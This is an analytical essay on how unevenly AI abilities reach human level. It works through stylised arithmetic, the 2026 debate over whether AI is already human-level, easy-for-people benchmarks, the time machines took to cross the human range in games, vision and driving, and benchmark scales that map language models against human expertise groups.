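AI's best ability reaches the human level in year 0, its average in year 12 and its weakest ability in year 30. In year 12 it is exactly human-level on average, but none of its five abilities is within the human range, because three are better than the best human's and two are worse than a weak performer's.

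The date when AI matches humans on average also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If AI reaches 0 on ability i in year tᵢ, its score in year t is 10(t − tᵢ). With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the weighted average is 10(t − Σwᵢtᵢ), which reaches 0 in year Σwᵢtᵢ. Equal weights give year 12. Leaving out dexterity, on the view that it has nothing to do with intelligence, gives year 7.5. Giving it half the total weight and splitting the rest equally gives year 18.75. These last two weightings are Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y. Whatever the weights, the average is below 0 before year 0 and above 0 after year 30.

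By the time AI matches a typical professional at its weakest ability, it is far ahead in its other abilities. In year 30, its smallest lead over the best human in those other abilities is 110 points, in visual perception, while the whole human range is only 40 points wide. If all abilities improve at the same speed v, and ability i matches a typical professional at time tᵢ, then AI's lead over that professional in ability i is v(t_last − tᵢ) when the last ability catches up at time t_last.

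People conclude from this kind of arithmetic that a true human equivalent may never exist, because a machine with no subhuman abilities left will be superhuman at nearly everything. They also conclude that the period of mixed ability may be long. In the example, AI is better than the best human at factual recall from year 2, but worse than a weak performer at dexterity until year 28. For those 26 years it is superhuman at one and subhuman at the other, although it takes only four years to cross the human range in each ability.

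Both conclusions are correct in the example. Two forecasters may be predicting the same events even if one says there will be no human-equivalent stage and the other expects decades in which people and machines are good at different things.

The length of the mixed period comes from the invented dates. Real abilities won't all improve at the same speed, and some have a ceiling, so AI can't keep extending its lead in them. Developers may also focus on whichever weakness makes their product least useful, perhaps with help from the AI's stronger abilities. If dexterity improved by 30 points a year from year 12, it would reach the typical professional's level in year 18 instead of year 30, only a year after visual perception.

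### Whether AI has already reached the human level

In a February 2026 Nature article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does. They used an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argued that this doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, nor does it require a humanlike mind.

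Erika Johnson, who summarized the article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. A machine meets the Turing-test level by conversing adequately, the expert level by winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman level by making revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four professors held that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third. In one Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

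Philosophers were divided over whether LLMs had reached human-level intelligence. One reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replied that they had done so more than two years earlier, and another wrote, "No, of course not."

In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias to require control of a body, which humans have. In the example above, they have left out dexterity. That is defensible if the subject is thinking, but it greatly changes the date at which AI counts as matching humans.

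Other objections concern what intelligence is. Tim Maudlin argued in the same discussion that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behavior. Even if these objections are correct, they don't affect when machines will perform as well as people.

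A reply in Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), disputed the performance itself. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus said that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that high benchmark scores don't establish this. They described an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models and people often reached the same verdicts, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. They also said that language models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks and relied on people to set up and correct their work.

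Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, arguing that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. This part of their reply is out of date. By November 2026, AI had contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and there was a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Neither problem is obscure. Their criticism of AI's reliability has held up better.

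Much of this disagreement is about which abilities have to reach the human level. Chen and his co-authors require a broad set of abilities at a level that would impress us in an individual person. Their critics require that no essential ability be missing. In year 12 of the example, a broad set is present and an essential ability may well be missing, so both sides could be right. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) disagrees with some details of the *Nature* article but objects more to the question it asks.

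### Questions that are easy for people

In November 2026, Google researchers measured AI's weakest abilities. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find simple and that it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had gotten it wrong and at least three of four people could solve its original version with pen and paper.

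The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, sixteen correct answers in all, the same five averaged 86 percent. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

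Requiring a model to answer a question correctly in all sixteen tries inevitably lowers its score somewhat. If a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent made its errors at random, it would get all sixteen right only 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because it fails a few questions nearly every time and almost never fails the rest. The other models near the top are less consistent from one try to the next.

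The 86 percent doesn't show that these models are less reliable than people, because Kelly and colleagues tested people only once per question and only on the original questions. People scored 90.8 percent. If errors were random, a person with that accuracy would get sixteen in a row right about a fifth of the time. People's errors probably aren't random either, so their true figure could be much higher, but nobody has measured it. On a single try, the best models already beat the average person at questions chosen to be easy for people and hard for machines.

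The exam gives better evidence of jaggedness when we compare the kinds of questions that people and models get wrong. On the larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84 percent, and least accurate on mathematics and following procedures, at 76 percent. On the final set, the order was reversed for models, which scored 98 percent on mathematics and procedures and 83 percent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Selecting questions that had fooled a model may exaggerate this pattern, but it can't easily explain why people did worst on the kinds of questions where models did best.

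Giving a model more thinking time doesn't make its abilities more even. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision.

Newer models have improved quickly at vision, however. The consistency score for vision rose from 74 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 90 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31 percent in version 5.1 to 62 percent in version 5.2. A weakness need not last for decades, at least for simple questions about pictures. The exam doesn't test manual dexterity or long projects, where the gaps may close more slowly.

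### The case for one scale

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the objection a quibble, like dismissing the idea of larger-than-human machines because "largeness" is ill-defined. The comparison is a good one. A crane is larger than a person by height, weight or volume, so we don't need to choose a definition. We do need one for a kite, which can be wider than a person but much lighter. Similarly, "smarter than humans" will be clear enough for a machine that is far ahead at everything, but unclear for earlier systems that are ahead at some things and behind at others.

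The argument for a single scale is stronger if abilities tend to go together, as they do in people. Scores on the math and verbal sections of the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, so one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), psychologists have proposed anything from a single general factor to seven primary abilities, and one way to reconcile these proposals is a hierarchy with a general factor at the top. Tests based on such theories predict academic success and job performance, so a single score can be useful even though intelligence has many parts.

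*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that something similar is true of AI models. It reports consistency scores in four broad categories: mathematics and procedures, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision. A model that ranks high in one category usually ranks high in the others, with rank correlations between pairs of categories of about 0.76 to 0.96. Agreement this strong makes it reasonable to combine many benchmarks into one index of capability. However, the figures come from only 18 models, ranging from small, cheap ones to the best available. These differences in size and effort probably make the correlations higher than they would be among similar models.

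The pattern is much weaker for individual questions. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition, writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people but not in AI. On the exam, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail a close variant of it. The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* finds a single notion of intelligence useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, but not for comparing models with different kinds of abilities. I think this middle position is about right.

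Even a very strong general factor among AI models wouldn't show where people belong on the scale. Models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at vision, and the same may be true of people, but the typical model is relatively better at mathematics and the typical person at vision. A scale built from mathematics questions would therefore place a model higher relative to people than a scale built from vision questions would. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper on the Mensa Foundation's website, describes artificial general intelligence as reflecting the variance that AI systems' scores share. That shared variance could be used to rank the systems against one another, but not to determine which of them was human-level.

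Another way to get a single scale is to measure output, such as the value of the work a system does or the research progress it makes. An employer can compare two workers' results without a theory of intelligence. Measuring output also avoids weighting abilities arbitrarily, because a weakness counts only as much as it reduces output.

But what AI can produce depends on whether people work with it. Suppose a job needs all five abilities from the example, at the level of a typical professional. AI can't do the job alone until year 30. If a person does the manual work, AI can do the rest from year 17. This is why the definition of AI-human parity in research compares what a company's AI systems *alone* would achieve with what its human researchers alone would. In research that needs no manual work, AI could reach parity while it was still much worse than a person at manual tasks.

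## How long machines took to cross the human range in games, vision and driving

In chess, Go and some other tasks, people and machines get scores on the same scale, so researchers can work out when machines crossed the human range without first agreeing on what intelligence is. AI Impacts did this for several tasks, mostly in October 2020. For each task, it chose a beginner score and a score for the best humans it could find data on, then looked for the year in which a machine first reached each one.

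The table gives their results and adds poker, which comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used the same template.

| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Higher rating than any human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | 30 years or more |
| English draughts | Beginner, 1956 to 1961 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
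| Limit hold'em poker | Above-average player, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 20 years |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained people, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert level, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 years |

The marks are not equivalent across rows. The times for poker and diabetic retinopathy leave out the lower part of the human range, and the "trained person" in the ImageNet row is one person who had practiced on a few hundred pictures.

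### Chess

The Elo system predicts that a player rated D points above an opponent will score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. If K is 10, a player 200 points ahead gains 2.4 rating points by winning and drops 7.6 by losing.

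AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at 800 and the top of the human range at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first complete chess program dates from about 1957, and the roboticist Hans Moravec rated a machine from that year at around 800, though he gave no source. If he was right, machines played as well as beginners as soon as they could play a whole game. This fits Scott Alexander's suggestion that the weakest human players play almost as badly as possible.

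IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997, so Grace's earlier article gave a crossing time of about four decades. But winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player. AI Impacts preferred the later date of 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Kasparov, the highest-rated human up to then, had peaked at 2851.

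Chess programs kept improving after that. By July 2020 the best one was rated 3558, which implies an expected score of 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. They crossed the human range slowly, but the averages show no slowdown at the level of the best human, though averages over such long periods could conceal slow spells.

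Elo ratings only measure differences among players who play one another, and programs on the Swedish list mostly play other programs, so 2902 on that list may not quite equal 2902 among humans. Only a very large error would change the conclusion, though. If the list rated programs 100 points too high, machines passed the best human about two years later than AI Impacts calculated.

Chess progress may be getting harder now that programs play far above the human range. A computer-chess forum thread titled *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling* gives a much smaller gain than the 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware that Grace reported for older programs, though the figures are not strictly comparable because extra processor cores help less than faster ones. When both sides play almost perfectly, nearly every game is a draw, so even a real improvement adds few points. One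 contributor pointed out that an older version of the program Stockfish drew so many games against itself that it might have seemed close to perfect, yet the latest version is measurably stronger.

### Go

Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The estimate relies on informed guesses, partly from someone who wrote a leading Go program and who warned that early programs rarely entered tournaments. Programs may well have passed beginners earlier, so they took at least thirty years to cross the human range.

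Grace also relied partly on inference to date when machines passed the best human Go player. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. In October DeepMind announced a version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasoned that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11 percent of games, the October version would beat him more than half the time.

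A score of 89 percent corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Chess programs took more than seven years to gain that much after they passed the best human, while AlphaGo took five months. Games against a closely related program may exaggerate a program's gain against other opponents, but AlphaGo clearly did not stall at the top of the human range.

The six-month crossing described on Slate Star Codex ended in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the eighteen-time world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Those six months cover only the professional ranks, which are at the top of the human range and also seem to be closer together than the lower ranks. Programs had taken much longer to reach that level. More computing power doesn't fully explain why the last stage was so fast. Readers of Alexander's essay noted in the comments that an early AlphaGo ran on 1,200 ordinary processors and 170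 graphics chips, while the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine. DeepMind had found a better method, which a forecaster extending the old trend in 2014 would have missed.

### Draughts, poker and StarCraft

English draughts, or checkers, leaves machines the least room to surpass the best human. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the program that computer scientist Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 probably played at beginner level or better. In 1994 a program called Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook took the title without winning a game in the match, so it is fairer to call it level with the champion than superhuman.

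In 2007 researchers proved that either side in checkers can force a draw from the starting position, and found how to do it. So no program can do better than draw against a person who makes no mistakes. If Tinsley had lived and kept his form, the results of matches against him might have leveled off at the human level for this reason alone. AI Impacts notes that programs could still get better at beating weaker players.

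Poker programs show no sign of a pause near the human level. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of bets, they took 18 years to go from above average to unbeatable. In no-limit hold'em, which is computationally harder, the program Claudico finished slightly behind human professionals in 2015, a result counted as a statistical tie. Its successor Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin two years later. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* cautions that poker programs have played almost exclusively against professionals and one another, so the dates when they reached lower levels of human skill are unreliable.

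The StarCraft figure needs more care. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures from 1998, when the first game in the series came out, to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional known as MaNa. People who write StarCraft programs think a simple one could already have beaten a new player in 1998. MaNa was a strong player but only about thirteenth in the 2018 championship standings, and the match used StarCraft II rather than the original game. Korzekwa labels the end point "superhuman" in his table but claims only a high professional level in his text.

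Many observers thought AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019) considers this mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move the camera as people do. Under those rules, it outperformed 99.8 percent of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. That is still within the human range, so the record for StarCraft stops before machines have finished crossing it.

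### Photographs and eye disease

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. In its annual contest, a program could guess five categories for each picture and was right if one of them matched the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner mark at a 19 percent error rate, the median for five untrained people who tried the task. The upper mark is 5.1 percent, the error rate of the better of two trained annotators. The best program's error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 15.3 percent in 2012, which passed the beginner mark. In 2015 a program reached 4.5 percent.

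Three years is by far the shortest time in the table, but this human range is also unusually small. Centuries of study and millions of players have raised the top standard in chess, whereas hardly anyone practices sorting pictures into a thousand categories. Much of the difference between the two groups of people is knowledge of the categories. Most human errors came from confusing similar classes, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a class existed, according to a paper on a program that beat the trained annotator in early 2015.

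*AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1 percent error rate as its mark for an *average* human. It sets the beginner mark at about twice that rate and the superhuman mark at half. By these marks, machines took from 2013 to 2017 to cross the human range.

AI Impacts found that progress on ImageNet was slower after 2015, but how much slower depends on the units. The error rate fell by 3.6 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2015, and by about 1 point a year over the next two years, as it dropped to half the human rate. Measured as a proportion of the remaining errors, the slowdown was much milder, from about 33 percent a year to about 25 percent. Crossing time is the same on any scale, as the formula in the first section implies. But unless progress stops completely, a slowdown on one scale can be a steady pace or even a speed-up on another.

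Part of the slowdown came from flaws in the test. Around 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. When researchers sorted the mistakes of a 2016 program with a 3.3 percent error rate, only 43 percent were clearly real errors. In the rest, the label was wrong, the label meant nearly the same as the program's answer, or the labeled object was not the obvious subject of the picture.

Machine progress in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, looks more like a plateau. Doctors diagnose the disease from images. Aysja Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts the average for 14 ophthalmologists at 82 percent sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes caught) and 95 percent specificity (the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared). The first automatic system, in 1996, had 88 percent sensitivity and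 84 percent specificity. In 2016 a Google system matched a group of eight ophthalmologists, with 98 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity. Johnson says this progress took about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart.

Other systems in those twenty years scored 86 and 77, then 97 and 59, then 94 and 72, none clearly better than the first. The research teams used different sets of images and did not all look for the same degree of disease, so the first system may have had an easier test. If the scores are comparable, there was no progress for two decades just below the expert level, until Google applied deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples.

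It is also hard to tell what has happened since, because researchers grade both doctors and programs against the pooled opinion of several experts, and a program that detected something the whole panel had missed would be marked wrong. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* describes a later study in which an algorithm was more accurate than general ophthalmologists and about as accurate as retina specialists. A system in Thailand matched specialists in real clinics but rejected 8 to 39 percent of images for poor quality, according to Retinal Physician.

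### Driving

Alexander had only an impression to support his 2017 description of self-driving cars as stuck inside the human range, and better evidence would have been hard to find. Crashes that cause injuries are so rare that a company's cars have to drive a very long way before anyone can see whether they are improving. In the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo now operates, human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, and a serious injury about once in five million miles.

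Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. These counts include crashes caused by other drivers, so even a perfect driver would have some.

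An independent analysis supports Waymo's figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

Waymo's cars have therefore passed the average driver on the streets where they work, and the progress that seemed to have stopped in 2017 had only slowed. It is less certain that they have passed the best drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. To match Waymo, a group of careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average injury-crash rate. Nobody knows whether such a group exists, because there are no good records of how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

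*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes to compare Waymo's system with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. Waymo (2022) reported that its system avoided more collisions than the model did. This is good evidence of superhuman reactions, since Waymo says that no real person is so consistently attentive. But the model driver starts from whatever situation Waymo's system has driven into, so the test doesn't measure how well the system avoids dangerous situations in the first place.

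In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on the U.S. Route 101 freeway, and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had after similar incidents in May. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

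The 82 percent figure has no bearing on this problem because the comparison leaves out freeways. It is also weak evidence of how well the cars drive on ice, one of Alexander's examples of what machines handled badly, since none of the five cities in the data gets much snow. Remote staff also help the cars when they run into difficulty. A licensed human can usually deal with a closed lane or an officer's signal without calling anyone, so driving is still a jagged ability.

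Progress on city streets may also have leveled off for now. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent both in Waymo's analysis at about 170 million miles and in its June 2026 update at 220 million. For the cumulative reduction to stay at 82 percent, the reduction over the latest 100 million miles must have been between about 80 and 84 percent. It is too early to call this a plateau, because Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so those 100 million miles cover less than half a year, and the company was also expanding during that time.

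### Which crossings get measured

A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that people hold contests against machines only where both have a chance. This makes long crossings easier to notice. Suppose that machines enter the human range on two new tasks every year, and take two years to cross it on one and forty years on the other. After forty years, two short crossings and forty long ones will be in progress at any time, so about 95 percent of the tasks on which people and machines compete will be slow ones, even though half of all crossings are fast.

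Grace knew of fewer cases in which machines had crossed the human range in years rather than decades, and said the most obvious were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. Fast crossings may be rare among difficult tasks, but some may also have gone unrecorded, because when machines master a task in a year or two there is little time to test beginners, experts and successive programs on it.

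Lists of completed crossings have the opposite bias, because they omit tasks on which machines are still below the best humans. Handling objects is one such task, and machines could take longer to cross the human range there than they did in chess. The sample is also small. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, the index to its series, lists five tasks, four of which are games. Grace pointed out that although chess, Go, poker and backgammon programs used different algorithms, the games are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions.

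Hardware is another reason for caution. Older chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and each extra move multiplied the number of positions. If the factor is six, a computer must be six times as fast to look one move further ahead. With speed doubling every eighteen months, that takes almost four years, so exponential growth in hardware produces a slow, steady gain in skill. AI that improves mainly through better algorithms or more training data need not progress this way. Grace's rough calculation from brain size suggested that such AI might gain much more from each doubling of hardware. She added that it isn't clear why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one.

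DeepMind's AlphaZero used a more general method. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and DeepMind reported that it reached a superhuman level within a day. That was the training time of a single system, built sixty years after the first complete chess program. Other programs had already been better than every human for eleven years, so this result doesn't show how long a general method would take at a task that no machine had yet mastered.

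## How fast general-purpose models have crossed the human range

A large language model can do thousands of tasks, and each new version is usually better than the last at most of them. This makes language models a better test than single-task chess programs of how long a general method takes to cross the human range. They are also harder to measure, because no rating list covers both people and language models, and a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and the much stronger GPT-2 would both score zero on research mathematics, while two recent models of different ability can both get nearly everything right on a test of common sense.

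### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

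A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above scores 88 percent. This is essentially the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. If models A and B both took an easy benchmark, and B and C both took a hard one, B connects A to C. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the fit unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by it. The researchers therefore set the zero and the unit by fixing the values for WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

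The calculation used no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI's updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 41 benchmarks and reports scores on a scale with larger numbers.

### Adding people to the scale

A score of 2.65 means little by itself. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in March 2026, adds people to the scale by treating groups of them as models. The lab collected human scores from earlier studies and sorted them by expertise. The average humans are mostly crowd workers. Skilled generalists have an advanced education in a field other than the one being tested, while domain experts work professionally in the tested field or have, or are studying for, a PhD in it. Committee scores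 are majority votes or team results.

| Group | Score | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Almost reached by March 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Models gained 1.99 units in the 29 months from average human to domain expert, or about 0.82 units a year. The top performer is another 1.99 units above the expert, so at the same speed the rest of the way takes another 29 months. The whole trip from average to top then lasts 58 months, nearly five years. (The lab changed the set of benchmarks and moved the zero, so its 0.82 units a year isn't comparable with the 0.55 in the original paper.)

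Five years is far longer than the single day that Scott Alexander once read Yudkowsky's diagram as allowing, and about a tenth of the time that chess programs needed. The comparison with chess slightly overstates the speed of language models, because the chess figure starts from a beginner and the five-year figure starts from an average person.

The lab fitted a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each date and took every date in the table from that line, so the steady pace follows from the method and isn't a separate finding.

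### How much weight the dates can bear

Most of the human groups have only two to four scores each, and the top-performer group has two. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students, scored 90 percent on a set of hard competition problems, and a top player scored 90 percent on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. The lab gives Fields medalists as an example of top performers, but the data include no individual Fields medalist's score.

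Scores near the top of a benchmark also give only a rough estimate of someone's position on the scale. By the formula, someone who scores 90 percent is ln(0.9/0.1)/α = 2.20/α units above the benchmark's difficulty, and someone who scores 95 percent is 2.94/α units above it. If the slope α is 1, the difference is 0.75 units, or eleven months of AI progress. The lab's forecast interval of May 2027 to March 2028 leaves out uncertainty about the top performer's position, so the true interval is surely a good deal wider.

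The expert level is similarly uncertain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of experts scored 81 percent and another scored 70 percent. The only other expert score, on a different test, is an estimate by that test's creators.

A more awkward problem is that the lab had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks. These eight, which include puzzles with colored grids and questions about everyday physical situations, are easy for people and were hard for AI. When the lab put them back, the average human ranked above both the domain expert and the skilled generalist.

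The ranking implausibly placed crowd workers above scientists in science because the groups had taken different tests. Crowd workers had mostly taken tests that are easy for people, and high marks on these counted for a lot because models did badly on them. The experts had mostly taken hard exams. As an experiment, the lab gave generalists and experts full marks on every test where average people had scored above 90 percent. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, who still ranked higher than seems right.

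So the dates apply to technical and scientific questions with definite answers. A commenter on the post objected that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab agreed that matching experts on these tests doesn't mean replacing them at work.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a different objection, that the sizes of the gaps depend on the assumed curve. The logistic curve σ determines how many units separate a score of 27 percent from a score of 50 percent, but other curves would fit the benchmark data about as well. The index is therefore good evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better. He adds that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

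This weakens the forecast more than the history. If models outscored experts in 2025, they did so on any scale that preserves the order of scores, so the crossing time doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The forecast of October 2027 does depend on it, because it comes from extending a straight line, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

### Four scales instead of one

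At the end of August 2026, the lab's researchers replaced the single scale with four. Each model and human group now has four ability scores, and each benchmark draws on the abilities in different proportions, so the researchers could restore the eight excluded benchmarks. They named the abilities after the tests that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer), and "legacy QA" (mostly older question-and-answer tests).

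The single forecast for the top of the human range falls apart into very different dates:

- In scientific knowledge, the best models are already above every human group, with a probability of 85 to 95 percent. Every model since 2023 is above the human scores on this scale.
- In agentic work, they were just reaching the skilled generalist in August 2026, and the trend takes them past a committee of experts by mid-2027.
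- In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average human. The trend reaches the domain expert in spring 2027 and the top performer in mid-2028.
- On the older tests people are still ahead, but only because nobody has given those tests to recent models.

On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81 percent and experts scored 43 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that scores on such tests depend more on broad recall across the whole field, which no single chemist has, than on the ability to do research.

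The new version also needs stronger assumptions. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker have a score, and without extra information the calculation gave different answers on different runs. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and favored estimates that put each new model in a family above its predecessor. These assumptions are sensible, but they mean that the researchers now assume the order of the human groups, which broke down in the first version. Even so, four of ten runs placed some human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average human in fluid intelligence but about to pass every group in agentic work.

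New results soon tested the forecast for fluid intelligence. On September 3, 2026, days after the researchers finished writing, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent on the latest of the abstract puzzle sets behind that scale. The model ran in standard software that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. With different software, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9 percent, according to EconoTimes (2026). Such a large difference makes it hard to place the model on a human scale. With either score, the forecast that the best experts would stay ahead on these puzzles until 2028 now looks cautious.

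### FrontierMath and the open problems of 2026

The index is most clearly out of date in mathematics. Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a collection of original problems whose answers a computer can check. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the hardest part, Tier 4. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and then turned the result into one problem. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

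AI models took fourteen months to solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) gives later scores of 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2 percent for Claude Fable 5 and, in September 2026, 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own.

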